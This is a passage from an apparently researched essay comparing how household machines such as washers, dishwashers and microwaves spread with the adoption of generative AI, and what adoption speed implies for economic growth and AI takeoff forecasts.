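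Waiting for a lower price can explain some of the delay in buying washing machines in America, but not all of it. In the 1920s, a family that washed by hand would have recovered the price of a machine in 2.7 to 5.3 years, depending on how much an hour of their time was worth. With a cut-off of about 5.3 years, many of these families had only a weak reason to buy at once. The average price then fell by about 6% a year from 1925 to 1929, and much faster in the Depression, so some of those who waited paid much less. But families who used commercial laundries and put a low value on their own time could have recovered the price within three years, so waiting for a cheaper machine does not explain why they held back. They may have disliked the work more than the payback formula allows for, or had no room for the tubs.

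Ownership figures alone don't show why some machines spread faster than others. A more useful record would show families' laundry bills, living space and savings before washers went on sale nearby, and which families then bought one. If families with space and savings bought promptly while similar families without savings did not, credit was the obstacle. If neither group bought, the machine was probably not worth its price to them.

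In Britain, purchase tax gave families a rational reason to wait, while the deposit rule made it harder to buy. Comparing sales before and after a change in only one of them would help separate their effects, if families had not expected the change.

The explanation for the dishwasher's slow spread seems to have changed over time. Many households had good reason to do without one until the 1950s, but by 1970 neither plumbing nor price was a serious obstacle for most homes. Part of the later delay was due to kitchens with no space for the machine. Whether friction explains the rest depends on how well dishwashers of that period worked. Researchers could have tested how well they worked by timing the washing-up in new homes where the builder had installed a dishwasher and in otherwise similar homes without one.

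Most households without a robot vacuum probably have good reason to do without. The Swiss study of free robots removed price and credit as obstacles, but it did not measure how many hours the robot saved, so it could not separate poor performance from habit. The California experiment found no clear saving from smart thermostats, so a household that bought one only to cut its bills may well have been disappointed.

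These cases partly support Griliches's prediction that when people seem to ignore a profitable change, a closer look will show it was less profitable than it appeared. For example, the engineers' forecasts for home insulation in Michigan were more than three times too high. However, the prediction is hard to disprove, since a critic can always find another hidden drawback. Unused dishwashers are probably the strongest case against it, because their owners no longer have to pay for them or make room for them.

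### What happens to the delay when the machine improves

Faster improvement shortens the wait when households are holding off until a machine is worth buying, but it may make no difference when a family is waiting for its next kitchen renovation. Suppose a machine starts with a payback time of 20 years, and its price for a given quality falls at a steady rate. The waiting rule gives the second column below, and the third column adds ten years of delay that do not depend on the machine.

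| Yearly rate of improvement | Years until worth buying | Years until purchase, with ten years of friction |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 18 | 28 |
| 16% | 11 | 21 |
| 32% | 7 | 17 |

Quadrupling the rate of improvement cuts the first delay by more than half, but not by three quarters, because faster improvement also gives buyers more reason to wait for the next model. The total delay, which includes friction, falls by only about 40%, and friction's share of it rises from about a third to well over half.

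Forecasters could fit the original data perfectly by treating the 28-year wait as all friction or as all rational waiting. For a machine that improves four times as fast, those who assumed friction would predict the same 28-year wait, while those who assumed rational waiting would expect any friction to disappear as well.

Friction does not necessarily delay adoption by a fixed number of years, though. In Narayanan and Pace's model, it makes buyers less responsive to price, so adoption still takes half as long if the price falls twice as fast. They also expect some frictions, such as existing contracts, to weaken over time. The farmers Griliches studied were likewise convinced sooner when the gain was larger. If doubt is the main obstacle, people should adopt a much better machine sooner.

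Better design overcame some of the friction that slowed household machines, but not all of it. The automatic washer removed the need to stand at the wringer, and the countertop microwave fitted into kitchens that had no room for the first models. Dishwashers have also become much more efficient, but the share of owners who leave theirs idle barely changed between 2015 and 2024.

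## The adoption of generative AI compared with household machines

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, became popular after the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the spring of 2025, less than two and a half years later, about half of Americans aged 18–64 were using some form of it, up from almost none. Television, which spread faster than the other household machines, took about four years to go from 10% to 50% of homes.

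AI's adoption may be less exceptional than this comparison suggests if new products in general now spread faster than they did in the 1950s. Using a free chatbot may also not be comparable to owning a household machine.

### Has diffusion sped up?

Van den Bulte (2000), in *New product diffusion acceleration*, studied 31 electrical household durables in the United States between 1923 and 1996 and found that newer products spread faster. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its maximum adoption level, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. An early comparison of home appliances by year of introduction found no sign of this acceleration.

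Van den Bulte found that rising purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale explained almost all the differences in how fast products spread. After adjusting for these factors, he found no remaining trend toward faster spread. Households had become richer over time, and fast-spreading products such as the video recorder appeared only late in the data. There is therefore little reason to expect a product to spread faster just because it is new.

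These estimates leave out the slow years before a product reaches 5% of households. They also depend on an estimated ceiling for each product. If the ceiling for a recent product was set too low, the product would seem to have spread faster than it did.

### Epoch AI's trend

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 analysis by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, fits trend lines to a chart of how American households adopted technologies. The time a technology took to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extending the trends to 2022 gives about eight years to reach 10% and ten and a half to reach 30%. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later. The ChatGPT figures are approximate, because Epoch AI estimated them from worldwide user numbers and the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website.

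In the same chart, later technologies took at least as long as earlier ones to reach 10% ownership. They spread faster only at higher levels of ownership. ChatGPT's fast early adoption therefore departed from the earlier pattern.

To fit the lines, Epoch AI kept only technologies that reached 70% of households in data ending in 2005. It acknowledges the selection bias but doubts that it changes the conclusion much. The cutoff excluded the internet and would also exclude the dishwasher, which was in 58% of homes in 2005. It also exaggerates the speed-up, because a technology from 1900 could take a century to reach 70% and still count, while one from 1990 had to get there within 15 years. Including the slower technologies would lengthen the predicted times, so ChatGPT would look even faster by comparison.

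A more serious difficulty is that Epoch AI compares individuals who use ChatGPT every week with households that own a machine. It considers the two similar enough, but a household would count if just one member used ChatGPT. If 10% of adults used it and were spread randomly across homes, about 19% of two-adult households would contain a user. Weekly use is also a stricter test than ownership, which includes machines that nobody runs. Ownership is stricter in another way, because most owners had to pay for their machine.

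A Census Bureau survey from June 2025 comes closer to measuring household penetration. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The share ranged from 40% of households with incomes under $25,000 to 77% of those with $150,000 or more. Income made a much bigger difference to refrigerator ownership in large Southern cities in the 1930s. Only 4.5% of respondents said they had used AI instead of hiring someone, the closest equivalent to buying a washer to save on the laundry bill.

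### Trying AI and using it regularly

Three quarters of American adults had used generative AI at least once by late 2026, but only 30% used it every day, according to a study by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*).

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) introduced a series of surveys that tracks use over time. The results, published in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, show that 44.6% of people aged 18–64 used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. A logistic curve through those two figures takes 11 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if the ceiling is 100%, and about eight years if it is 80%. Both are slower than television, which took seven and a half years.

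But both curves would have reached 10% of the ceiling by 2019 or 2020, well before ChatGPT existed. Adoption must have begun with a burst that doesn't fit a logistic curve, then slowed to roughly television's pace.

Gottfried and colleagues found lower use in February 2026, when 49% of adults said they used a chatbot and 24% did so daily. Their sample includes people aged 65 and over, about three quarters of whom never use one. In 2024, 33% of adults said they had *ever used* a chatbot. That figure includes people who had tried one and stopped, so the share of adults who use chatbots probably rose by more than 16 percentage points.

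Other surveys give very different results. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports that 52% of adults used AI weekly in February 2026 and 65% did by May. The February figure is higher than the share who used a chatbot at all in Pew's survey that month. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that use on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Both figures are lower than the 24% Pew found using chatbots daily in February. With gaps this large, changes within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys.

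### How much work people do with AI

Far more people use AI at work than the share of working time it assists would suggest. The first three rows below come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the last divides the hours saved by the share of workers who used AI in the past week:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
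| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Hours saved per weekly user | 5.7% | 5.6% |

A saving of 5.6% is about two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week. The saving per user hardly changed in almost two years, although AI models improved greatly. People who started later may have had less use for AI, which would hide larger savings among earlier users. Workers also estimated the savings themselves, and nobody checked their estimates the way the California researchers checked thermostat savings against energy meters.

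If the share of work hours assisted by AI follows a logistic curve through the figures for 2024 and 2026, it takes 13 to 17 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. This holds for any ceiling between 20% and 100% of work hours. By the same measure, the refrigerator took 13 years and the microwave oven took 15, so AI is spreading at about the same pace as these appliances did.

Even this may be too fast. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports the same series of surveys, gives only 5.3% of work hours for August 2026. With that endpoint, the climb takes about 26 to 33 years. The tracker's figure for workers using AI is also lower, at 40.5%, but elsewhere it gives about 44%, so the drop may be partly due to a different calculation.

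Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption at work "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

Use was also light on home computers. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked the browsing of a large sample of American households from 2021 to 2024. By the end of 2024, 16.3% had opened ChatGPT at least once, but it took up 0.40% of browsing time, or about 14 seconds per hour of browsing. If households that had tried it browsed as much as the others, they spent about 90 seconds per hour on it. The data leave out phones, so they understate total use.

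Blank and colleagues also estimate that adopting ChatGPT raises leisure browsing about four and a half times but does not change the time spent on productive browsing, such as education and job hunting. They infer that ChatGPT makes people about twice as efficient at productive tasks online. The increase in leisure browsing seems far too large for a site people used so little. The estimate relies on differences in what households browsed in 2021, when the pandemic had moved much schoolwork online, so households with students may have changed their browsing for reasons other than ChatGPT.

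### Firms

Adoption figures for firms depend heavily on whether they measure the share of firms or the share of workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but 78% of workers had an employer that did. Both can be true because 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees and the largest firms are the most likely to use AI.

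Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use the same Census Bureau survey to put the share of firms using AI at 24% in October 2026, up from 10% a year earlier. Half of the increase came when the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and it began asking about using AI in any business function. The share immediately rose to 17%.

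FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for AI in September 2026. This appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, and Epoch AI suspects that they adopt technology early. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

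### Which year starts the clock

As with the microwave oven, the starting date largely determines how fast AI appears to have spread. Half of working-age adults were using generative AI by about April 2025. The table counts the years from four possible starting points:

| Start | Event | Years until half of working-age adults used it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition | About 12 |
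| 2019 | GPT-2, an early text generator | About 6 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a much more capable one | About 5 |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | 2.4 |

Epoch AI's trend predicts 12 years to reach 50% adoption. Counted from AlexNet in 2012, AI adoption would match the trend exactly, but AlexNet classified images and could not write text. Epoch AI considers models from before about 2020 too poor to serve as a starting point. Counted from GPT-3, AI adoption was still more than twice as fast as predicted.

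Esposito and Zhang start the clock at the first usable product, which they take to be GPT-2. They also date the point at which personal computers and generative AI gained a mass-market standard, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. The choice matters a great deal for use at work:

| Technology | Share of workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market standard |
|---|---|---|---|
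| Computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 | No date given |
| Generative AI | 45% in 2026 | 7 | 3.5 |

Generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet did, if its start is dated to GPT-2. If its start is dated to ChatGPT's release in 2022, it took less than a third as long to become as common there as computers did after the IBM PC. The 2022 date is better for a comparison with household machines because ChatGPT was the first version that many ordinary people could easily use, like the countertop microwave of 1967, while GPT-2 was closer to the six-foot microwave ovens of 1947.

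### Why a chatbot is easier to adopt than an appliance

A chatbot avoids most of the obstacles that slowed household machines. It runs on a phone or computer that most people already have, so it needs no drain or kitchen space, and tenants don't need a landlord's permission to use it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives this use of existing devices as one reason for AI's rapid spread, along with its usefulness and the fact that people can operate it by typing or speaking.

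A free chatbot also removes the reason to wait for a better model. In the waiting rule, the benefit needed to justify buying now is proportional to the price, so when the price is zero, any net benefit is enough. An early user can switch to a better model for free, whereas a family that bought a wringer washer in 1936 would have had to buy a second machine to get the automatic that went on sale the following year. Trying a chatbot takes only a few minutes, while trying a washer required a home demonstration and trying hybrid corn took a whole growing season.

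But the adoption figures for generative AI leave out the decades that computers, phones and internet connections took to spread, much as Scott's washing machine figures leave out the wait for electricity. A new kind of AI that needed its own equipment, such as a household robot, would not start with the advantage of running on devices people already own.

The remaining obstacles are mostly doubts about whether AI is worth using. When Pew asked people who did not use chatbots why, 60% said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% said privacy and 45% said inaccurate answers. Only 29% cited not knowing how to use one. A chatbot that makes mistakes takes time to supervise, as a wringer washer did, because someone has to check its answers.

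Only about 20% of the non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If all of that 20% started and nobody stopped, use would rise from 49% to about 59% of adults. This is weak evidence of a ceiling on adoption, since few people in early 2022 could have predicted that they would soon be using a chatbot.

Some workers, such as medical secretaries, also face rules about what they may do with AI. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use it, whereas researchers would predict 61% from their tasks. Equitable Growth attributes gaps like this to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. It also finds that workers with at least six months' experience with AI use it for more of their tasks. This suggests that people need time to learn what it can do, although those who started first may have had the most uses for it.

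### What free use leaves out

Chatbot user numbers are a poor counterpart to washing machine ownership because chatbots are so easy to try. A family that bought a washer in 1925 spent more than six weeks of factory wages on it, while someone who asks a chatbot one question has spent nothing and may never return. That person is more like a family that watched one of Maytag's free demonstrations. Only one in six demonstrations led to a sale, so counting every family that saw one as an adopter would have made adoption look six times as high.

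Paying for a subscription is closer to buying a household machine than using a free chatbot is. Epoch AI cites reports that 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users paid in April 2025, or 4%, down from 5.5% in January 2024. If American users paid at the same rate, about 1.2% of Americans had a subscription when 30% were using ChatGPT weekly. American users were probably more likely to pay than users in poorer countries, so the true share may have been close to 1.7%, the average penetration at which sales of post-war household products took off. Those products took an average of six years to reach that level, compared with about two and a half for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's start was unusually fast even counting only paying users.

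Payment is an imperfect test of adoption too. Someone who uses a free AI tool every day has adopted AI more fully than a family has adopted a dishwasher it never runs.

### Ordinary or unprecedented?

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk published in November, that the adoption of generative AI so far has been "totally normal, and boring even". He says early users show others what a technology can do, and those people try it and keep it if it helps them. Most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they trust their own experience more and stop using products that disappoint them.

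The free Roombas fit this account well, since some households made them part of their routine and others soon stopped using them. But Vinsel mainly describes how people decide, and they could decide that way faster than usual. The claim that most people adopt slowly is harder to reconcile with half of working-age adults using AI within two and a half years, unless many of them were only experimenting.

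The opposite case rests on the speed of AI adoption. Appel and colleagues, in a report from the AI company Anthropic, call that speed "unprecedented" and note that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* reports that 64% of adults had used AI in the past month at the turn of 2026. The polling firm calculates that AI spread about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones. This calculation compares the share of people who had used AI at least once in a month with the spread of products that people had to buy.

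Free phone apps are a fairer comparison than household machines for how quickly people first tried generative AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users worldwide in about two months, much faster than Instagram. But according to Epoch AI, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads may have grown even faster. Both were free apps for phones people already had, so much of ChatGPT's early speed probably came from how easy it was to get.

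Generative AI has therefore gained users faster than any of the household machines, but its share of working time has grown at an ordinary pace. If near-daily use really more than doubled between March and August 2026, and hours of work with AI start to rise as fast, the estimate of 13 to 17 years will soon be much too long.

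## What the household record implies for AI growth and takeoff forecasts

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. A year later, Epoch AI released a model in which the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all work tasks. Much of the gap comes from different views of what AI will be able to do, but some comes from different assumptions about how quickly people will use it. The household record can help check those assumptions about speed of use.

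### A model with no adoption lag

In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment in chips and research raises "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Above a threshold, the share of work tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. The same chips run the "digital workers" that do those tasks. *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way.

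A single imaginary planner makes every decision in the model, knows the future and tries to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the planner uses AI for a task once AI can do it and the benefits exceed the costs. Nobody has to hear about the AI first, try it out or persuade a manager. GATE therefore makes the strongest form of the assumption that people quickly adopt automation that pays for itself.

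The model does make it expensive to produce AI quickly. With the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, doubling the world's stock of AI chips within a year costs ten times their normal price. Users can also switch on three further obstacles: workers who cannot change tasks, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and developers who receive only part of the benefit of their research. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, switched on all three, and the simulated economy still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks. None of these obstacles delays adoption by a firm that could already profit from using AI.

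GATE's own equations give a rough idea of what such a delay would do. The model treats tasks as complements, so having plenty of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks, with as many digital workers as anyone could want, and people move to the remaining tasks. The economy's total labour input is then

(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

times what it was without AI. Here ρ measures how easily one task can replace another, and its default value is −0.65. If people cannot move to other tasks, the exponent is 1/ρ.

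| Share of tasks AI does | Labour input if people can change tasks | Labour input if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |

If AI could do 30% of tasks but firms used it for only 10%, labour input would rise by at most about 30%, instead of 150%. The rest of the gain would come later, as more firms adopted AI, unless adoption levelled off first.

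Epoch AI does not present GATE's results as its own predictions. Potlogea and Ho call the default result for 2027, growth of 23%, extremely unlikely. They are also puzzled that GATE's planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a project as large as OpenAI's Stargate came to $500 billion. Slow adoption alone probably can't explain this fiftyfold difference. Investors who expect it should invest less, but at an interest rate of 5%, a 20-year delay reduces the present value of a future profit by only about 60%.

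*On not feeling the AGI*, a commentary on GATE, objects that the model omits regulatory, legal and social friction, and with it the most interesting questions about a future without a takeoff. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that critics have pointed out the lack of diffusion in GATE, but reply that it also omits things that would speed up growth, such as progress in technologies other than AI.

### Forecasts that include adoption

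OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) use past adoption curves directly in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They multiply three numbers: the productivity gain on a task when workers use AI, the share of tasks that AI can speed up, and the share of firms that use AI in their core business. They set the gain at 30%. The share of tasks ranges from about 10–30% in farming, mining and construction to 50–80% in finance and other knowledge-intensive services.

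Filippucci and colleagues project the share of firms using AI with S-curves based on the spread of electricity in a slow scenario, computers and the internet in a medium one, and mobile phones in a fast one. In these scenarios, 30% to about 60% of American firms use AI in their core business by 2034. AI adds 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2–0.8 points in Italy and Japan. For comparison, they estimate that information technology contributed about 1–1.5 points a year during the American boom of the 1990s.

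Adoption speed explains only part of that range, because the slow scenario also assumes that AI can do less. American adoption in 2034 is about twice as high in the fast scenario as in the slow one, but the gain is more than three times as large. The rest must come from the larger share of tasks that AI can speed up in the fast scenario. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or myth* (2024), put the American gain at 0.4–0.9 points a year.

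Acemoglu's figure is much lower because he expected AI to pay for itself in so few cases. He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of work tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which is under 5% of all tasks. His forecast is therefore compatible with firms promptly adopting whatever pays for itself.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects slow adoption. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he writes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he thinks AI will be faster. He expects AI to raise growth by half a percentage point a year, which he describes as "very much a guess".

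### Forecasts of capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes some of the boldest predictions about what AI will be able to do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means an AI company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

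Neither milestone requires anyone outside an AI company to adopt anything, so both predictions could come true in a year when most offices work much as they do now. Readers who treat them as growth forecasts are adding an assumption about adoption, probably that people will use AI systems soon after the systems become capable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. They expect the three to happen at different speeds and the large economic effects to take decades. They also reject the idea of a fast takeoff, but they give no growth rate or probabilities, so their forecast is harder to check than the OECD's.

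In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan lists what slows each stage. Products have to become reliable and fit particular uses, which took decades for self-driving cars. Then organisations, laws and norms have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these limits would remain even if AI learned to improve itself, because they lie outside the AI system.

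Narayanan and Kapoor mention a small piece of evidence for treating capability and effects separately. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the second point. Someone forecasting robot vacuums in 2002 could likewise have been right about the technology and wrong about its social effects.

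None of these forecasts appears to take its adoption rate from household appliances. The closest is Lambert's *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), which describes AI as in the first five years of a fifty-year diffusion. Lambert contrasts AI with the sewing machines, indoor plumbing and other goods that earlier industrial revolutions brought into homes, but he compares how visible the benefits were and uses no ownership figures. He expects the average American's home and appliances to be much the same in fifty years.

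### How much adoption speed matters for growth

A simple calculation shows what the household curves would mean for growth. Suppose AI cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up 20% of the economy. Once everyone has adopted it, the economy can produce about

30% × 20% = 6%

more with the same resources. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where adoption rises by r/4 of the ceiling per year. If D is the number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, then r is 2·ln(9)/D, and the most AI can add to growth in any year is

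6% × ln(9)/(2D) ≈ 6.6/D percentage points.

The table applies this to the speeds at which four household machines spread, and to round figures of 8 and 30 years. The last column starts from a year when adoption is 10%.

| Adoption as fast as | Years from 10% to 90% | Largest addition to yearly growth | Total gain over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 7.5 | 0.9 points | 5.2% |
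| Illustrative fast case | 8 | 0.8 points | 5.2% |
| Refrigerator | 13 | 0.5 points | 4.0% |
| Illustrative slow case | 30 | 0.2 points | 1.3% |
| Washing machine | 34 | 0.2 points | 1.1% |
| Dishwasher | 62 | 0.1 points | 0.5% |

Adoption speed matters a lot for a ten-year forecast. If AI spread like the television, nearly all the gain would arrive within the decade, compared with less than a tenth if it spread like the dishwasher. But no row comes close to 20% growth, because a 6% gain is too small to produce it at any plausible adoption speed.

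If AI eventually doubles output, however, it would at its peak add about nine percentage points to annual growth if adoption took 8 years, and about two and a half if it took 30. Even the slower adoption would roughly double a rich country's normal growth rate. So someone who thinks AI will eventually do most work can't justify an ordinary growth forecast just by assuming that AI spreads as slowly as the washing machine did.

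The calculation also treats AI as a single invention that stays the same while it spreads. Suppose instead that AI improves every year, and that each year's improvement adds 1% to output once everyone has adopted it. If every improvement takes the same time to spread, annual growth eventually rises by one percentage point, whether that time is 8 years or 30. Slower adoption only delays the increase. Growth is half a point higher when the first improvement is half adopted.

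The estimate leaves out several effects that would raise it. AI could create new products as well as make existing ones cheaper, and it could speed up research in other fields. Building data centres also adds to output before anyone uses them. The estimate also leaves out effects that would lower it, such as the cost of retraining staff and the spending of firms that pay for AI but hardly use it, just as some households own dishwashers they rarely use.

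### AI research inside the labs

Takeoff means a rapid acceleration of AI capability or economic growth once AI can do most of the work that produces either. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each system can help build a better one. This route to takeoff requires adoption only by the few companies already building AI.

There is now evidence that this has started. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, according to Lifland and colleagues. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version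 of their model.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

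Household adoption curves provide almost no evidence about AI companies' use of their own models to speed up research. The curves describe how millions of buyers, most of whom know little about a machine, gradually decide to get one. An AI company using its own model is both manufacturer and customer. Unlike a household, it doesn't need a salesman to persuade it or a landlord's permission, and its staff know better than anyone what the model can do. Even if 99% of firms ignored AI for thirty years, that would not by itself stop a handful of companies from using it to speed up their research.

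Slow adoption elsewhere could still affect the labs' funding. The labs need chips for their experiments, and they pay for them with customer revenue or with capital from investors who expect such revenue later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use revenue as one of two new ways to estimate how far AI is from automating coding, though they prefer the speed-up that programmers get from AI. If customers adopted slowly, the revenue method would presumably give later dates even if the models kept improving. The effect on the labs is probably modest for a forecast of only the next year or two, because they have already bought many of the chips.

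Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both kinds of bottleneck hold, AI and the economy improve each other slowly, over decades. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers can get more out of the same chips, and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. Appliance sales can't settle this dispute because it is about how research works.

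The wringer washer still needed someone beside it, which suggests that the work left to people could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the remaining 20%, research would go only five times faster. METR's finding that there are no bottlenecks so far suggests that this limit is still some way off.

### Automation of ordinary work

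A takeoff in economic growth needs many more adopters. Offices, shops, hospitals and government departments would have to hand over a large part of their work to AI. The household record is most relevant to this argument because it shows how long large numbers of people took to start using machines already on sale.

The household record is consistent with AI taking anywhere from under 8 years to spread, like the television, to 62 years, like the dishwasher. If AI takes 13 to 17 years to spread, as the recent rise in its share of working hours implies, it would add at most 0.4–0.5 percentage points to annual growth in the illustration above.

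Growth could also disappoint if AI spreads quickly but part of a process still depends on people. Cowen gives the example of drug research, where patients would get few of the benefits if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the regulator could approve no more than before. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a discussion of an essay by the economist, makes the same point about innovation in general, arguing that as long as turning an idea into a finished product requires people, their part of the work becomes the bottleneck.

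GATE partly includes this effect because it treats tasks as complements, and it still produces very fast growth. The disagreement is therefore about how hard the last tasks are to replace and how long people keep doing them. A forecaster in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* is only 70–80% sure that even a cheap AI as good as humans at everything would lead to growth of more than 30% a year. If such an AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, that estimate implies at most a 35–40% chance that it leads to such growth by then, before allowing for any delay.

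Household data are relevant to the years before AI can run a whole firm without human staff, when existing firms have to fit AI around their employees. Those years account for much of the difference between forecasts for the next decade. The data probably shouldn't determine a forecast for what happens once such AI exists, because no household machine did anything similar.

### Robots and factories

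In a third route to takeoff, AI would design and operate robots that would build more factories, power stations and robots. The robots matter because software alone can't lay bricks or change a hospital bed. In its announcement of GATE, Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE assumes AI without a body can replace people at every task, although many tasks would in practice need robots.

For AI growth, the main delay may be in production, whether or not buyers hesitate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some economists doubt explosive growth because power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. GATE's documentation cites a study of 635 chip factories, in which the average time from the start of construction to production was about 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region.

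Suppose robot factories began with 1% of the total capacity the economy needed and could double it every two years. Even if every customer ordered on the first day, meeting demand would take between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years, which is as long as the refrigerator took to spread. If capacity doubled every year, it would take less than seven years.

*Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* argues that shortages would not hold things up for long. If a profitable product needed a scarce part, people or AI systems would redesign the product to work without it. The post adds that there is plenty of land for solar panels and that permits are easy to get for off-grid sites. This is a good argument against a permanent limit, but a weaker one about timing, since somebody still has to test the redesigned product and build a factory to make it.

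The household record helps predict where robots would go first. Robot vacuums do badly in cluttered homes, and dishwashers are much more common in new homes than in old ones. New factories designed for robots would avoid such problems, while older workplaces might keep their human staff until the next major refit. But a company whose robots build its own factories does not need to persuade households to buy robots, so household ownership curves are of little use in forecasting how fast it could grow.

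### Competition

People who expect rapid adoption often reply that households are a bad guide to firms, because a firm that ignores a cheaper way of working may lose its customers. Households with washing machines also rarely did their neighbors' laundry, whereas an efficient firm can take over its rivals' business. If it does, AI can do a large share of the work even though few firms have adopted it.

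Competition is a good reason to expect firms to adopt AI faster than households adopted the dishwasher. The historical evidence for this is weak, though, since most of the industrial innovations in the survey that Manuelli and Seshadri cite took 15–30 years to spread. Competition also speeds adoption only if newcomers can undercut established firms, which is hard when winning customers depends on a licence, a reputation or a long contract.

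Large parts of the economy face little competition. Among these, Cowen expects government and the sectors that depend on government money to adopt AI slowly. He also expects their share of the economy to grow, because goods from the efficient sectors become cheap and people spend a smaller part of their income on them. AI's effect on growth would then shrink over time even if competitive firms adopted it quickly.

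Small firms may also have good reason to hold back from adopting AI. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a bakery with five bakers, each of whom costs $48,000 a year and spends about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. Replacing that work with a computer vision system would save about $14,000 a year, much less than the system costs. A bakery of this size would not gain by buying one, even if it faced strong competition from other bakeries.

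### Installation
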